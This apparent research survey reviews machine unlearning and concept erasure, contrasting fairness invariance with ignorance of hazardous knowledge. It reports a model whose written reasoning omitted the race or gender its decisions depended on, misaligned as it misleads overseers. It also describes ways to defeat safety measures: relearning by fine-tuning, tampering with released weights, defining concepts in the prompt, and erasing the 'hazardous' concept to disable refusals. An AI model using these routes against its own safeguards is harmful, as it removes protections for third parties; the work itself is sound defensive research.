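Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to detect suppression without further training. They applied 12 unlearning methods to an image classifier to make it forget one class, such as birds. Most methods reduced accuracy on that class to zero or nearly zero.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a representation into many separate features, to find the features most specific to birds. For each of these they replaced the unlearned model's value with

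$$\hat h = h_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}}),$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's value for the same image and $\alpha$ is 10. If the unlearned model had lost the class, they reasoned, this should not bring it back. In fact, several methods went from 0% to 100% on birds, and the researchers concluded that most methods only suppress.

That conclusion is hard to accept because a retrained model failed the test too. The researchers retrained a copy without the bird photographs, and the test raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 96% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They may well be right that the model had already learned the relevant features from its earlier training on a much larger image collection. But the test also inserts the original model's response to each image, greatly amplified. If a feature's value is 1 in the original and 0 in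 the unlearned model, the test sets it to 10. A high score therefore shows that the later layers still respond to a strong bird signal, but not that the unlearned model could have produced that signal itself.

The test can also err in the other direction. If a method leaves the chosen layer's representation untouched, then $h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}}$ is zero, the intervention changes nothing, and the method appears to have deleted everything. This might explain the one perfect result, from a method called EU-K, which stayed at 0% everywhere. EU-K resets some of the network's layers. If these all come after the tested layer, the bird features in the earlier layers may be intact.

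The experiment was also about image classes rather than written knowledge. The relearning studies are much better evidence that edits to language models leave knowledge behind.

### Editing the representations of words

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, point out that most unlearning methods change only a language model's inner layers. These methods leave the embeddings unchanged, which are the table of vectors where the model looks up each token before those layers run. The vector for "Hogwarts" already holds a good deal of information about Harry Potter, so a model that keeps this table can relearn the rest more easily.

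Their method, EMBER, first approximates each token's embedding as a sum of features:

$$e_t \approx \sum_{i} Y_{i,t}\, z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is a direction that a small group of tokens shares and $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it token $t$ contains. To find the features that belong to a concept, EMBER compares how strongly each one appears in tokens found only in texts about the concept and in tokens found only in neutral texts. A language model then checks the candidates. Finally, EMBER subtracts the concept's features from the embeddings of the tokens that contain them. It changes at most 174 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, or about 0.14%.

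The researchers combined EMBER with several methods that edit the inner layers, and erased 18 concepts one at a time. CRISP trains a model to suppress features linked to the concept, and SNMF removes such features directly from the weights. These are average results for Llama-3.1-8B on four-choice questions, where chance is 25%. The last column shows general knowledge after erasure but before relearning.

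| Method | Concept accuracy after erasure (%) | After relearning (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | – | 65.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 62.2 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 62.0 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 59.3 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 60.4 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 60.4 |

RMU alone reduced the model's accuracy to chance, but relearning restored about three quarters of what was lost. Adding EMBER to RMU barely changed the score before relearning but made a large difference afterwards, so testing only before relearning would have missed the benefit. With SNMF and EMBER, relearning restored only six points. The researchers suggest that methods that locate knowledge before editing it may resist relearning better than those based on fine-tuning.

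With SNMF and EMBER, however, accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels, fell from 92% to 76%. After the same combination erased Valentine's Day, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it repeated itself endlessly when asked for a romantic film. Suslik and colleagues edited only English tokens and expect an erased concept to remain available in other languages. They also warn that in some models an attacker with the weights could bypass the edited table.

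It is unclear how far these results apply to weapons. The erased concepts include Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, each with a recognisable vocabulary. Much of what makes a virology protocol dangerous may lie in the sequence of its steps and in ordinary words and numbers, such as "37 degrees", that nobody could erase from an assistant's vocabulary.

The format of the questions matters here too, because a model that can no longer produce an answer may still recognise it in a list. PISCES, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, which also edits features in the weights, reduced accuracy on open questions to as little as 7.7% of the original. When Suslik and colleagues tested it with multiple-choice questions, it did so poorly that they left it out of their main comparison.

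### Training without the texts

In 2023 a commenter on the forum post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) suggested that it would be more direct to leave the small share of information that ought to be secret out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this two years later. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. The first 500 billion tokens came from a general collection of text, and the last 50 billion were richer in instructions and specialist material. They trained one model on all of the data and the others on filtered versions.

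The full filter had two stages. The first checked each document for key terms, which another language model had listed from the 24,453 biology documents in WMDP's forget set. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. For the rest, a small classifier estimated how likely each document was to contain hazardous knowledge and rejected it if the estimate was above a set threshold. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

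The strictest filter skipped the second stage, the classifier, and removed every document with two or more listed terms. That was 8.4% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.4% in the second. A more lenient version used the classifier only in the second part, where it kept nearly half of the flagged documents, so the filter removed 5.0% of the documents in that part.

Filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking against ordinary questions. The filtered models scored at chance on a version of WMDP's biology questions that doesn't show the answer choices together. They lost no measurable ability in subjects unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

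The difference appeared when the researchers tried to train the knowledge into the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the best edited ones. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, left the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge unchanged. Only one tampering attack, which disturbed the models' internal activations, beat the filtered models more easily than a rival defence. It worked only on multiple-choice questions, so it may have made the models better at guessing.

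These results fit the definition of ignorance well. A filtered model is close to the reference model and has little to recover, so most of what it gains from fine-tuning is new learning. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models and suggest using them to study unlearning. A filtered model could provide the comparison that ELM's fine-tuning test lacked.

A filter based on a list of terms will miss a document that describes a technique in other words, and any filter for web text has to handle many languages. The filter also removes harmless material, since a word like "pathogen" appears in plenty of ordinary medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues admit that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

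### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their result is enough to make a model safe to release. 300 million tokens is still a small amount, about 0.06% of each model's training data, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand.

The researchers think that data may be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous training data would have to find experts to write or select it, perhaps for tens of thousands of dollars. Data is plausibly the bigger obstacle for a lone attacker, but much less so for a state, which may already employ such experts. They concede that nobody yet understands how the effort of assembling such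 data relates to the success of the attack.

The experiment may overstate how well filtering works. The models are small, have had no training as chatbots, and barely reached 50% on WMDP when unfiltered. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remains, and an experiment on models this small can hardly test that. Filtering also did nothing to stop the models from using hazardous information in a prompt.

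The researchers tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the forget set in two ways, one with errors that only an expert would notice and one with the content changed beyond recognition, and mixed the results into the later part of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess, and that thousands of separately invented errors did not form a coherent false belief.

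Adding circuit breaking was more useful because it made filtered models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on internal activations. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it a text containing the answer.

Several leading developers have said that they filter hazardous material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed or how it had checked the effect.

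### Copying only what the model shows

Distillation is a compromise between editing a model and retraining from scratch. A developer first suppresses the knowledge in an existing model, using any method that keeps it out of the outputs, and then trains a new network to imitate those outputs. The new network starts from random weights and learns only from this imitation, so it has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that remains in the old model but never appears in its outputs. The new network can therefore end up close to ignorant of knowledge that was only suppressed in the old one.

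*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Lee and colleagues, also tested a version that needs less computation. It adds random noise to a copy of the suppressed model's weights, then trains the damaged copy to match the undamaged model's outputs. Adding more noise requires more retraining but leaves less hidden knowledge. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

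O'Brien and colleagues point out that these experiments only tested models with up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. Even with a saving of 20% to 40%, the method would still be very expensive for a leading model. The new network can also learn hazardous details if they appear in the old model's outputs that it is trained to imitate.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of removal in a model released for general use. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments in which the model practised tasks by trial and error, while preserving the model's general coding skills.

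The drop in the hacking score that Constantin reported, from 90.5% to 81%, is larger than it looks, because scores near 100% have little room to differ. The share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If the two versions differed only in the cyber material, the drop is a fair estimate of how much that material contributed to the score. But removing it cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33%. Kimi K3 was already capable at hacking. When NIST, the US standards agency, tested it on a different hacking benchmark, it outperformed the most cyber-capable open-weight model of June 2026.

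Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the removal could not take out anything Kimi K3 had already learned. It was therefore not filtering in the sense of *Deep Ignorance*.

A test score also doesn't measure how much hazardous knowledge the model would regain with further training. This matters more for Moonshot's model than for one that stays on a company's servers, because Moonshot has published the weights. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates their release to 4 November. Measuring what training brings back would require a comparison with a similar model that had never seen any cyber material. That may be impossible for a skill like hacking, since ordinary programming teaches so much of it.

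Moonshot aimed for less than ignorance. It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it judged them against the best hacking ability available anywhere. That standard is lenient if the strongest models belong to companies that monitor users and refuse dangerous requests, because an attacker who cannot get help from those models may gain a great deal from a weaker one that runs on private computers without those controls. Moonshot argues that releasing the weights lets more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, although the same skill also helps attackers.

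## Why neither goal implies the other

Invariance concerns information in a model's input, while ignorance concerns information in its weights. Neither is a stronger version of the other, although researchers measure both by how little information somebody can extract. For example, an applicant's gender is in the application, but it doesn't affect an invariant screener's score. When a user asks an ignorant assistant how to make a pathogen, the method is not in the question or in the assistant's weights.

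### Information from the input and from the weights

Write a model's output as $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ the weights. To test the screener for invariance, a tester keeps the weights fixed and varies the application. In its independence version, invariance to gender means

$$I\big(f(X; w);\, Z\big) = 0.$$

The application $X$ may reveal the gender $Z$, but the output reveals nothing about it.

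For ignorance, the uncertain quantity is a fact about the world. Suppose that one of fifty plausible conditions makes an experiment work, and call that condition $K$. To someone who has read none of the relevant papers, all fifty are equally likely, so the answer is worth $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. If a different condition had worked, the papers would have reported that one, and training on them would have produced different weights. So the weights can carry information about $K$, and so can a prompt $X$. Together they reveal

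$$I(X, w; K) = I(X; K) + I(w; K \mid X).$$

The first term on the right is what the user supplies, and the second is what the weights add. Ignorance requires the second term to be close to zero for any prompts an attacker might choose. The definition with a budget is more lenient, because it also allows weights that hold $K$ in a form nobody can extract within that budget. If the user pastes in a paper that states $K$, the prompt supplies all 5.6 bits and the weights can add none, so a correct answer is not evidence against ignorance.

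A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is ignorant of every such fact, but it is invariant to hardly anything because almost any change to its input will change its output. Conversely, a program could store an encyclopaedia and give every application 50 points. Its scores would be invariant to everything, but the program would not be ignorant, because anyone who opened its file could read the encyclopaedia.

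Some theoretical work does link the two kinds of information. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a representation $z$ invariant to a nuisance $n$ if $I(z; n) = 0$, and they measure what the weights hold about the training data $D$ by $I(w; D)$. If $z$ keeps everything in the input $x$ that matters for the task $y$, they prove that

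$$I(z; n) \le I(z; x) - I(x; y),$$

so a representation that retains less of the input also retains less about nuisances. They then show that the information in the weights bounds the information in the representation, so a network that memorises less should be more invariant. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) proves a similar link, but only for the information a network effectively uses, because the last layer of a trained classifier often retains enough to reconstruct the whole image.

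This result concerns the total amount of information a network stores about its training data, so it doesn't show that ignorance implies invariance. A network could store very little overall and still store one dangerous protocol, which takes up only a few pages. Achille and Soatto also define a nuisance as something statistically unrelated to the task. Gender usually doesn't fit that definition in a screener's training data, because the recruiters' decisions were often related to it.

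### Four CV screeners

Suppose every application gives a first name, a college and an exam mark. Gender has no influence on the marks and no statistical relation to them. Colleges A and B admit only women. Let the knowledge in question be which first names women usually have, and let the reference be a guess, which is right half the time. Here are four possible screeners:

| Screener | How it scores | Invariant to gender? | Ignorant of names? |
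|---|---|---|---|
| Letter screener | Uses the exam mark. Also stores a table of names and genders, for writing "Ms" or "Mr" in letters | Yes | No |
| College screener | Uses the exam mark, minus ten points for graduates of A or B | No | Yes |
| Name screener | Uses the exam mark, minus ten points if its table lists the name as a woman's | No | No |
| Coin flip | Ignores the application | Yes | Yes |

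The letter screener is invariant but not ignorant, and the college screener is the reverse, so neither goal implies the other. The coin flip has both properties but is useless. A better way to get both is to delete the table of names from the letter screener, which leaves a program that scores applicants on their exam marks and contains no information about names.

The college screener counts as ignorant only because the example carefully specifies the knowledge it lacks. Anyone who inspects the screener will see that it penalises A and B, and might guess what the two colleges have in common, so it holds a little information about which colleges admit only women. A real screener that treats women worse will usually contain such traces, but they amount to much less than an understanding of gender.

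Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reports that a team at Amazon began building software similar to the college screener in 2014. It gave applicants one to five stars, using 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It scored CVs higher if they used verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". On this account, the models had learned which words to reward, but they could have told someone little about gender beyond a list of words. Amazon made the software neutral to the terms it had noticed, but had no guarantee that other words wouldn't take their place, and it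 had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Knowing more about gender might have helped. In Kusner and colleagues' red-car example, the insurer could correct its overcharging only if it knew each driver's race.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, produced something close to the letter screener. They asked language models which applicants to interview, using pairs of CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. Prompts that warned against discrimination almost eliminated bias in simple tests. The bias returned when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white applicants and women over men.

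Their remedy works on the model's activations, which are its internal representations as it runs. From a separate set of artificial examples, they computed the average activation for each of two groups and took the difference as a direction $u$, after rescaling. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u.$$

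They did this for race and gender, at every layer and for every token. The gap in interview rates was then typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard's (a historically Black university) or nearby Georgetown's. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

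The edit changes activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights can run the model without the edit and ask it anything about gender. Karvonen and Marks don't claim otherwise; they wanted neutral decisions, and they point out that the model may still understand the stereotypes linking nursing with caregiving.

A model can depend on an attribute without mentioning it. For 63 CVs in one study, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never referred to either.

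### Putting the item in the prompt

A tester can put the item in question into the prompt and check whether the output changes. A change violates invariance but is compatible with ignorance. For the screener, the item is the applicant's gender, so the tester might replace a man's name with a woman's. An invariant screener must give the same score. For the assistant, the tester supplies a passage stating a hazardous fact and asks a question about it. An ignorant assistant may use the passage to answer correctly. It fails only if it can also answer without the passage or equivalent help.

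O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on their filtered and circuit-broken models. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from WMDP's forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models then took the test "closed-book", without the abstracts, and "open-book", with them.

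Filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test, which supplied an abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered model did slightly better because it could combine the abstract with what it had already learned. Models with circuit breaking, whether or not they were also filtered, often failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. But if an attacker first fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract, none of the defences worked.

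The researchers call the filtered models' open-book scores a negative result, and they are one for anyone trying to prevent misuse. But they are also the scores that models ignorant of the subject should get. The circuit-broken models' failures are evidence that they had trouble reading about this subject, but don't show whether they retained the facts. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that they did.

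The importance of the open-book result depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a trained virologist but less so for a novice who needs the passage explained. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use biology for trusted users only, while everyone else would get a model without that knowledge.

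### Models that can no longer read

Many unlearning methods fail the open-book test even on harmless material. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained models on TOFU, made them unlearn 5% of it, then asked about the unlearned facts with and without the answer in the prompt. They also tried adding a term to the training objectives of three methods, including RMU and NPO.

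The new term gives the edited model a question together with a passage that contains the answer. It then measures how far the model's predictions are from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training therefore penalises the edited model for answering differently from the original when the passage is in the prompt. These are scores from 0 to 1, as judged by another language model:

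| Method and model | Answer not in prompt | Answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, Gemma-2B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU with extra term, Gemma-2B | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| RMU, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| RMU with extra term, Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| NPO, Gemma-2B | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| NPO with extra term, Gemma-2B | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The RMU result fits how the method works. RMU pulls the representation of any text about the unlearned subject towards one point, whether the text is a question or a passage that answers it. When Peng and colleagues asked how an invented author used his native Kuwait in his writing, and supplied the answer, the RMU model just repeated the syllable "den".

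With the extra term, RMU gets the scores expected from an ignorant model. But a model that still held the facts and suppressed them whenever the prompt didn't contain them would get the same scores, and the training objective rewards that behavior. So the test can show that unlearning has damaged a model's reading, but not that the model is ignorant. Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to harmless material that a company has to remove, such as copyrighted book chapters or a user's records. A developer worried about weapons might prefer the model that outputs "den".

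*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) kept facts out from the start by training models on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184. For a model with 3 billion weights, accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 40.3% to 3.8% without a passage to read, but rose from 46.8% to 49.8% with one. The fall is partly built in, because the study also masked the names in the questions, and nobody can say where PERSON184 was born without more information.

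These models use masking twice, for different goals. Masking names in the training text keeps facts about people out of the weights, which makes the model more ignorant. Masking them in the prompt makes the model invariant to names by preventing the output from depending on whose name it was. A developer could do either without the other. Neither makes a model invariant to gender, because Cohen and colleagues left "he" and "she" in the text. Their software also missed 10% to 13% of the names.

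### What a user can define in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a model's ability to learn from its prompt makes unlearning inadequate for controlling what it will help with. They imagine a model that has learned that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer who wants to prevent all reasoning about tigers removes the tiger concept perfectly, but the model keeps "cat" and still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can then write that a "flurb" is a big striped cat and ask about flurbs. A user could get help with a bomb in the same way, by describing a substance with the right properties, if the model has kept enough ordinary chemistry.

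A better unlearning method can't prevent this, because even a model that had never encountered tigers would understand the definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to have limits too. Their argument doesn't apply to deletion requests, where the aim is only to remove the influence of somebody's data.

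The argument shows that ignorance cannot guarantee good behaviour, but how much this matters in practice depends on how much the user has to supply. Someone who can define a tiger already knows most of what there is to know about the concept. In the experiment with fifty possible conditions, describing the goal doesn't reveal which condition works, and a user who could state the condition wouldn't need to ask. The danger comes from cases between these two, where an attacker can describe the goal and the model can work out the rest from ordinary science.

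### Refusal depends on recognising hazards

Filters and refusals both require a model, or some software around it, to treat hazardous requests differently from harmless ones. Let $H$ be 1 if a request is hazardous and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if the assistant refuses. Selective refusal means that

$$\Pr(R = 1 \mid H = 1) > \Pr(R = 1 \mid H = 0),$$

while invariance to $H$ would make the two probabilities equal. Suppose that 2% of requests are hazardous, and that the assistant refuses 95% of these and 1% of the rest. Overall, it refuses about 2.9% of requests. An assistant with the same overall rate that was invariant to $H$ would refuse 2.9% of the hazardous requests too, and comply with the other 97%.

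The same follows if a developer makes a representation independent of $H$ and the model computes its decision from that representation alone. Erasing "hazardous" from the assistant, as one might erase gender from the screener, would therefore disable the assistant's safeguards. This is a known method of attack. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) warns that techniques closely related to concept erasure can bypass a language model's safety training, and Karvonen and Marks took their formula for reducing bias from research on refusal.

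RMU and circuit breaking also require the model to distinguish hazardous text from harmless text. If RMU worked perfectly, all hazardous texts would share one representation, which would mark them as hazardous. Filtered models don't need to recognise hazards when they run, because filtering identifies and removes hazardous documents before training. This difference also explains why filtered models will use a dangerous abstract in the prompt, while circuit-broken models tend to fail on it.

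The assistant can still be invariant to other attributes. For instance, whether it refuses a request should not depend on the user's gender.

### Erasing a concept from every layer

If an eraser removed every trace of a concept from every layer of a network, no part of the network could use the concept. It is then hard to see in what sense the network would still contain any knowledge of it, which is an obvious objection to separating the goals so sharply.

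If the developer applies the eraser to a finished model, the weights still hold what the model learned in training. An attacker with a copy of the weights can remove the eraser, just as they could remove Karvonen and Marks' edit. Meanwhile, honest users would have a model that couldn't use the concept even when they explained it in the prompt. So the model would be less useful than an ignorant one and no safer against tampering.

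The objection is stronger if erasure happens during training, so that the weights never learn the concept. Quirke and Belrose ran the closest available experiment. They erased information about the class, such as "ship", from small images instead of from a network's layers, then trained new networks to classify the edited images. LEACE gave every class the same average image. A new eraser, QLEACE, also gave every class the same covariances, which describe how pixel values vary together. Two other methods removed most or some of the covariance differences between classes. The "gradient-based" method adjusted the images step by step, and ALF-QLEACE applied the same transformation to every image.

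To measure how hard the classes were to learn, the researchers plotted the error on new images against the amount of training data and took the area under the curve. A higher number means slower learning. These are averages for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, after rescaling the pixel values:

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
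| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE raised the number by 17–19% for the two simpler networks, by 10% for Swin, and by 2% for ConvNeXt, though the ConvNeXt rise is within the variation between runs. So LEACE generally slowed learning, but the networks could still learn the classes from the information it left behind.

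QLEACE slowed the fully connected network most, but ConvNeXt learned much faster from QLEACE-edited images than from the originals, which Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. With the original pixel values, ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned more slowly after QLEACE than after any other method. After about 16 passes through the data, their error dropped sharply and ended up lower than that of networks trained on unedited images. The paper's conclusion attributes backfiring to all the quadratic methods, but its results show it only for QLEACE.

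QLEACE backfires because it transforms each class differently, and the transformation can itself reveal the class. Suppose an image is a single number. In class A it is $-1$ or $+1$, equally often, and in class B it is $-1$, 0 or $+1$, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. If the classes are the same size, the best possible guess is right 75% of the time. Both averages are 0, but the variance is 1 in A and one half in B. Multiplying every number in B by $\sqrt{2}$ makes the variances equal. It also turns the values in B into $-\sqrt{2}$, 0 and $\sqrt{2}$, none of which occurs in A, so a classifier can now be right every time. (QLEACE would change both classes and meet in the middle, with the same effect.)

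The experiment is a severe test, because training rewarded the networks for finding what the researchers had erased. A developer who wanted a model to be ignorant of something would be unlikely to train it to predict that thing, and image classes are quite unlike facts from virology papers. The results still show that equal averages, or even equal covariances, don't stop a network from learning a concept that is useful for its task.

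Complete erasure would stop it. Training computes the weights from the data $D$ and some random choices, so the weights cannot contain more information about a fact $K$ than the data do:

$$I(w; K) \le I(D; K).$$

If the right side is zero, the network is ignorant of $K$, so the objection is correct on that point. But this ignorance comes from removing information from the training data, as it does in filtering, and it doesn't make the network invariant. A network trained on perfectly erased images may still respond differently to unedited photographs of ships and cats, because nothing in its training taught it to ignore the differences between them.

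## Different adversaries, different tests

A screener can treat women unfairly without anyone intending it to. The biology assistant becomes dangerous mainly when someone tries to extract information from it. Invariance can also have an adversary, someone who wants to learn private information about a person from a model's outputs or from shared representations.

| | Biased decisions | Observer | User who wants help |
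|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Invariance of the output | Invariance of outputs or representations | Ignorance |
| Adversary | None needed | Someone inferring a person's attribute | Someone seeking hazardous knowledge |
| Where the secret lies | Often there is no secret | In the input | In the weights |
| Access that matters | Ordinary use | Outputs or representations, plus some people with a known attribute | Prompts, search tools and above all the weights |
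| Who suffers | The applicant | The person whose data it is | Third parties |
| What counts as failure | An average difference between groups | Usually, guessing better than chance on average | One success |

In the chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, the model that produced the shared representations is public, so hiding its weights would protect nobody. Someone who wants to make a pathogen would benefit most from having a model's weights, because they could then fine-tune the model as well as question it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways people can gain the ability to fine-tune a model: the developer publishes the weights, sells fine-tuning as a service, or loses the weights in a leak. The paper also notes that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose weights Meta published,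 did not include model tampering attacks.

The people involved also have different roles. The input describes the patient, who is the observer's victim. The person who asks the assistant about pathogens writes the input and is the adversary, and the victims are strangers.

### An average or a single success

Suppose a screener handles 100,000 applications, half of them from women, and selects women 1 percentage point less often than men. Women lose about 500 places, which matters, but most auditors would call the gap small. By contrast, if an assistant reveals a dangerous protocol in 1% of attempts, a user who asks 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Leak@k* (2025) measures this kind of leakage by sampling many answers to the same question. The user still has to recognise the right answer among the 300, which is easy for software, because the user can run it, and much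 harder for a laboratory protocol.

Averages can be misleading for invariance too. An observer who knows the answer for two people in 100 and guesses at random about the rest is right 51% of the time. This is a serious breach for those two people, even though the average is close to chance. Counterfactual invariance is also stricter than an average, because it fails if the decision would have changed for even one applicant.

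### Group gaps and swapped names

The difference between two groups' selection rates directly measures independence, and the same difference among equally qualified people measures separation. Both measurements need large samples. If a screener selects half of men and half of women on average, a test with 500 of each will still show a gap of more than 6 percentage points about one time in twenty.

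A group gap says nothing about ignorance. An assistant that explains to everybody how to make a pathogen has no gap at all.

Swapping the attribute, for instance by changing the name on a CV, comes closer to testing counterfactual invariance, because the tester compares two versions of the same application. The tester should count how many decisions change as well as calculate the average difference. If ten decisions in a hundred change in favour of men and ten in favour of women, the average difference is zero, but one applicant in five received a decision that depended on the name.

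Swapping the user's name shows only whether the assistant treats users alike. Swapping the subject of the question, say smallpox for roses, doesn't test for ignorance either, because any model that can read will answer the two questions differently, whether or not it knows anything dangerous.

### What a probe can find

A probe is a good test against an observer, since an observer would train the same kind of classifier. It is less suited to testing for biased decisions, because signs of gender in an application may remain in the screener's representation even if they don't affect the score. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the decisions are biased. A probe that performs at chance is weak evidence that they are unbiased, and no evidence if the tester ran it on the data used to fit LEACE.

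Testing for ignorance is hard mainly because the prompt also contains information. A probe that detects whether a question is about smallpox will succeed on a model that has never read about smallpox, because the word is in the question. A better probe is meant to predict the correct answer from the model's representation of the question. But it has to be trained on questions with known answers, and it may learn shortcuts from them, such as preferring long answers.

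Probing has also been hard to use for comparing methods. In *OpenUnlearning*, a framework for comparing unlearning methods and tests, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) found that models scored so poorly under probing that the results showed little pattern. In *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for models that handle images as well as text, scores were instead so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguished the methods. *Open-MMUnlearning* leaves probing out of its combined score for robustness.

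### Multiple-choice scores

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP. Papers on hazardous knowledge, however, often treat 25%, which is chance on a four-choice question, as the score of an ignorant model.

They also gave three language models the four answers without the question, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was trained on text from before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

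O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, which left 868. These are the percentages of correct answers from their own models, one unfiltered and two trained on filtered data:

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Remaining 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

On the full set, the strictly filtered model does worse than the rule of picking the longest answer, even though its score seems to show a fair amount of knowledge about hazardous biology. Its score on the remaining 868 questions is lower but still above 25%. That score may not reflect knowledge either, because some shortcuts remain in those questions. The published figures imply that the three models that saw only the answers scored about 27%, 29% and 34% on them, so a fair baseline for this subset is somewhat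 above 25%.

The removal may also have discarded some questions that do test knowledge, because a model that knows how influenza copies itself can sometimes pick the one true statement among four without seeing the question.

A second subset avoids the comparison between answers. The tester gives the model the question with one answer at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions such as "which of the following is the best?" or for answers such as "both A and D", so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076. The filtered models' chance-level scores come from this subset.

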